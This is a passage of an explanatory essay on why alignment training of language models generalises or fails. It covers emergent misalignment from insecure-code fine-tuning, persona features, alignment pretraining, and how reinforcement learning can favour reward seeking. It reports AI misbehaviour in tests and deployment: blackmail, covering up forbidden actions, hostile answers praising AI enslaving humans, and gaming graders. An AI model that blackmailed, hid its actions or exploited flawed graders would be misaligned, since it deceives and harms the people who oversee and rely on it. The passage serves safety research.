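The result depended on rewriting the answers as well as on the subject of the examples. To make the advice data, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, training on advice left misbehaviour at 19%, barely below the original 22%. Luo and colleagues had also found that rewriting answers changed behaviour far more than reweighting them did.

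In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report a related result for a version of Google's Gemini trained to imitate a teacher model's answers. The trained model had a tendency to blackmail in the same kind of test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed this tendency, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not. The rest of the data was evidently enough to produce it.

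*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

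The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues report that the effects of training on the best of the many datasets they compared carried over to their tests, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* also covered a limited set of situations, and its experiments used mostly small and medium-sized models.

More recent work shows that some fixes carry over when developers can measure the problem well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the result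 is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

### How narrow bad data can change everything

Bad conduct can also spread from a narrow set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans. The original model and a model fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate for the model trained on insecure code was about 6%.

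In another control, the answers contained the same kind of flawed code, but the user explained that it was for a computer security class. The effect almost completely disappeared. What the model learned about itself therefore depended on whether the flawed code betrayed the user or was a reasonable response to the request.

The variety of training examples also mattered. Betley and colleagues trained models on only 500 different examples, repeated so that the number of training steps stayed the same. These models were less misaligned than those trained on all 6,000 examples.

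The robot with separate weights for each kind of yard shows how variety can have this effect. Let all its weights start at 0, and suppose that a trip is worth 1 in each of $n$ kinds of yard. Each kind pushes its own weight up by some amount $x$, and pushes the general weight up by the same amount. The general weight therefore rises by $nx$ in total. A perfect fit requires

$$x + nx = 1, \quad \text{so the general weight is} \quad nx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

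The estimate for an unfamiliar kind of yard is 0.5 when the data contains one kind and 0.91 when it contains ten. Repeating the same yards would not change either figure.

If every example also shares a setting, part of the change goes there instead. Suppose all the training takes place in chat, and one more weight applies only in chat. It rises by $nx$ too, so the general weight ends at

$$\frac{n}{2n+1}$$

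which stays below one half however many chat examples the developer adds. If the developer includes a second setting with just as many examples, the general weight approaches two thirds. This may be why Kutasov and colleagues saw faster improvement on their test after they added descriptions of tools to some harmlessness training, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

The example leaves out the content of the answers, so it can't explain why advice carried over so well from chat to agents. In Betley's experiment, a stated purpose also did more than absorb half of the change. A helpful model would already write flawed code for a security class, so those examples taught it little. The same principle can make training on good conduct more effective. In one variant of *Teaching Claude Why*, good answers followed an instruction to be ruthless, which normally makes misbehaviour more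 likely. Training on these mismatched pairs reduced misbehaviour more than training without the instruction, probably because the instruction could not explain the good conduct.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later looked for the shared component inside a real model, GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they describe a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the pattern, and artificially strengthening it made the original model misbehave. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This suggests that the bad examples had mostly made an existing character more prominent, which would be easier to do and to undo than teaching a new one.

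In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but only if training also penalises changes to its behaviour in other fields. The broad solution, giving bad advice across fields, fitted the data well with a smaller change to the model. The same is true in the yard example, where raising the dry and general weights by 0.5 each is a smaller change, measured by the sum of squares, than raising the dry weight alone by 1.

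Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow training alters a model's internal activity even on unrelated text, strongly enough to reveal what the training was about. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this effect. Results from a narrow dataset may therefore overstate how far a trait would spread if the same examples were part of a normal training mix. Betley's data contained only insecure code, whereas a developer's real mix would contain much harmless material.

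### Good examples in pretraining

If models fall back on pretraining in unfamiliar situations, developers could change the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion of AI. Adding synthetic documents in which AIs behave well lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it. Both effects shrank but persisted after later training.

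Maini and colleagues, whose filtered models were sometimes easier to attack, combined filtering with other measures in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They rewrote harmful passages to put them in context, and added examples of refusals and text about why some behaviour is wrong. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the full set of measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Since the measures included both removing and adding text, we can't tell from this result how much the good examples contributed.

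Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on their documents after pretraining but before training it to hold conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories in which an AI behaves well and explains its decisions. None described the blackmail test. Training on a large collection of both kinds lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the earlier table because these experiments began from a model without the usual safety training and measured only blackmail.) The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer versions of the same text.

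The documents did not fully change how the models described themselves. The models' answers were closer to the constitution when they were asked what Claude believes than when they were asked what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Dispositions learned about a character called Claude may therefore not apply when the model is in another role.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits of training on constitutional documents survive later reinforcement learning. They used four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on such documents, and the advantage from the documents lasted until the end of the reinforcement learning. But this stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so the experiment did not test whether the advantage would survive rewards that favour misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect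 their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

### Does reinforcement learning of language models bootstrap?

In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Function approximation is always present, but how much of the rest of the deadly triad reappears depends on the method. Early systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT used PPO, in which a value network predicts the eventual reward from each point in an answer. The network can bootstrap because its training targets blend actual rewards with its own later predictions. However, the parameter that sets the blend, $\lambda$, is usually near 1, which gives those predictions little influence. VAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason, also uses a value network but trains it on complete returns, without bootstrapping.

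GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and others have widely adopted, has no value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This contains no estimate of later values, so there is no bootstrapping.

Both methods often make several updates from one batch of answers, and large systems may generate answers with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. This makes the data slightly off-policy, though much less so than the data in the Atari agents' replay buffers. An importance ratio corrects for the difference between the model that generated the answers and the one being trained, and training limits the ratio's influence, typically once it moves more than about 20% from 1. GRPO can still become unstable,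 but not through the runaway targets of the two-state example.

Oversampling is also limited because the model learns nothing from a prompt when every answer in a group gets the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. If a model misbehaves on 1% of its answers to a safety prompt, a group of 16 answers contains a bad one only about 15% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, this falls to 1.6%. The developer therefore has less to train on as failures become rarer, which also happened in the human-oversight experiments of Saunders and colleagues.

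Rewarding good conduct directly can still produce broad changes. OpenAI reported this for training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic situations. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, using GRPO with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. After 100 steps, the model behaved better in fields left out of training and resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. The same method had a much weaker effect on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their synthetic data were not good enough to improve those models, which also had less room for improvement.

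### What rewards do to an existing disposition

A model enters reinforcement learning with some traits already more common than others. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to a prompt, and let $s(y)$ be 1 if the answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest case, an update multiplies each probability by $1 + \eta A(y)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate and the advantages average zero. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

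$$\Delta T = \eta \sum_y \pi(y) A(y) s(y) = \eta\, \text{Cov}(A, s)$$

The change in how often a trait appears in a model's answers follows a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If 10% of answers contain flattery and their average advantage is 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the share to 10.5%. The share rises even if flattery doesn't cause the higher reward, as long as it occurs more often in good answers.

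*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with GRPO, first on a table of answer probabilities, where every term can be computed exactly. A trait became more common when it appeared in high-quality answers, even though the reward was for quality, not the trait, and less common when it appeared in poor ones. A trait that never appeared at the start could not emerge later. In a neural network, shared weights might still introduce such a trait as a side effect of training on something else.

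The share of answers that show a behaviour at the start of training matters less as training goes on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the log-odds of this share $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the behaviour's rewards are $g$ standard deviations higher than those of the alternatives, then in a simple version of the model each batch adds $\kappa\eta g$ to the log-odds, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method.

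Suppose $\kappa\eta$ is 0.01 and a bad behaviour has an advantage of $g = 1$. If the behaviour starts in 1% of answers, it reaches half of them after about 460 batches. If better safety data had first reduced it to 0.01%, it would take about 920 batches, so a hundredfold reduction delays the problem by about 460 batches. If $g$ is negative, the behaviour becomes rarer from the start.

The Beam developers fitted the constant to one training run and used it to predict the gains on each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The same constant also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Training on good examples before reinforcement learning therefore helps most when the later rewards favour the same conduct. Otherwise it may only delay a misbehaviour, unless it removes the behaviour so completely that the model never produces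 it during reinforcement learning.

### When varied training favours the wrong strategy

Variety looked like an advantage in the yard example because the general weight stood for something good. But varied training may also favour undesirable strategies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. These include reward seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and producing that, regardless of the intended task.

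A small calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by using a skill specific to that environment or by reasoning about the grader. Each specific skill starts 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. The model trains for 1,000 batches, and each batch adds 0.01 to the log-weight of every strategy it gives the model a chance to practise. This ignores that the gains shrink as success becomes common.

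With one environment, the specific skill and reasoning about the grader both gain 10, so the specific skill stays 100 times as common. With ten environments, each specific skill gets 100 batches and gains 1. Reasoning about the grader is useful in all 1,000 batches and still gains 10, so it ends up about 80 times as common as each specific skill.

*Physics of RL* describes a more careful toy model with the same tendency. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Training could also favor other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of similar motives, which carry different risks.

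The evidence from trained language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of a model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run and used synthetic documents to teach them that their grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as their users, wanted something else. The later copies sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of variety in the training environments, because that would require training several copies for the same length of time on different numbers of environments.

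Variety can still be worthwhile if this prediction is right, because varied training should also strengthen sincere attempts to do the task well, which are useful in every environment too. These attempts compete with reward-seeking only where the two lead to different answers. Suppose good conduct starts ten times as common as reward-seeking, the two earn the same in 95% of environments, and flawed graders in the other 5% give reward-seeking an extra 0.01 per batch. Reward-seeking then overtakes good conduct after about 4,600 batches. If the graders favoured good conduct in those environments instead, reward-seeking would fall further behind.

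So when a model learns from rewards, the advice to diversify should depend on how reliable the graders are. Each new environment adds coverage, but if its grader can be fooled, it also increases the advantage of a strategy that works in every environment. A developer could test new graders for exploits before adding their environments, and leave out those whose graders fail. Training the model to imitate varied examples, such as those in the advice dataset, carries less of this risk because no grader scores the model. The quality of the examples still depends on how the answers are written and selected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for rewards gave worse results than filtering with a separate judge.
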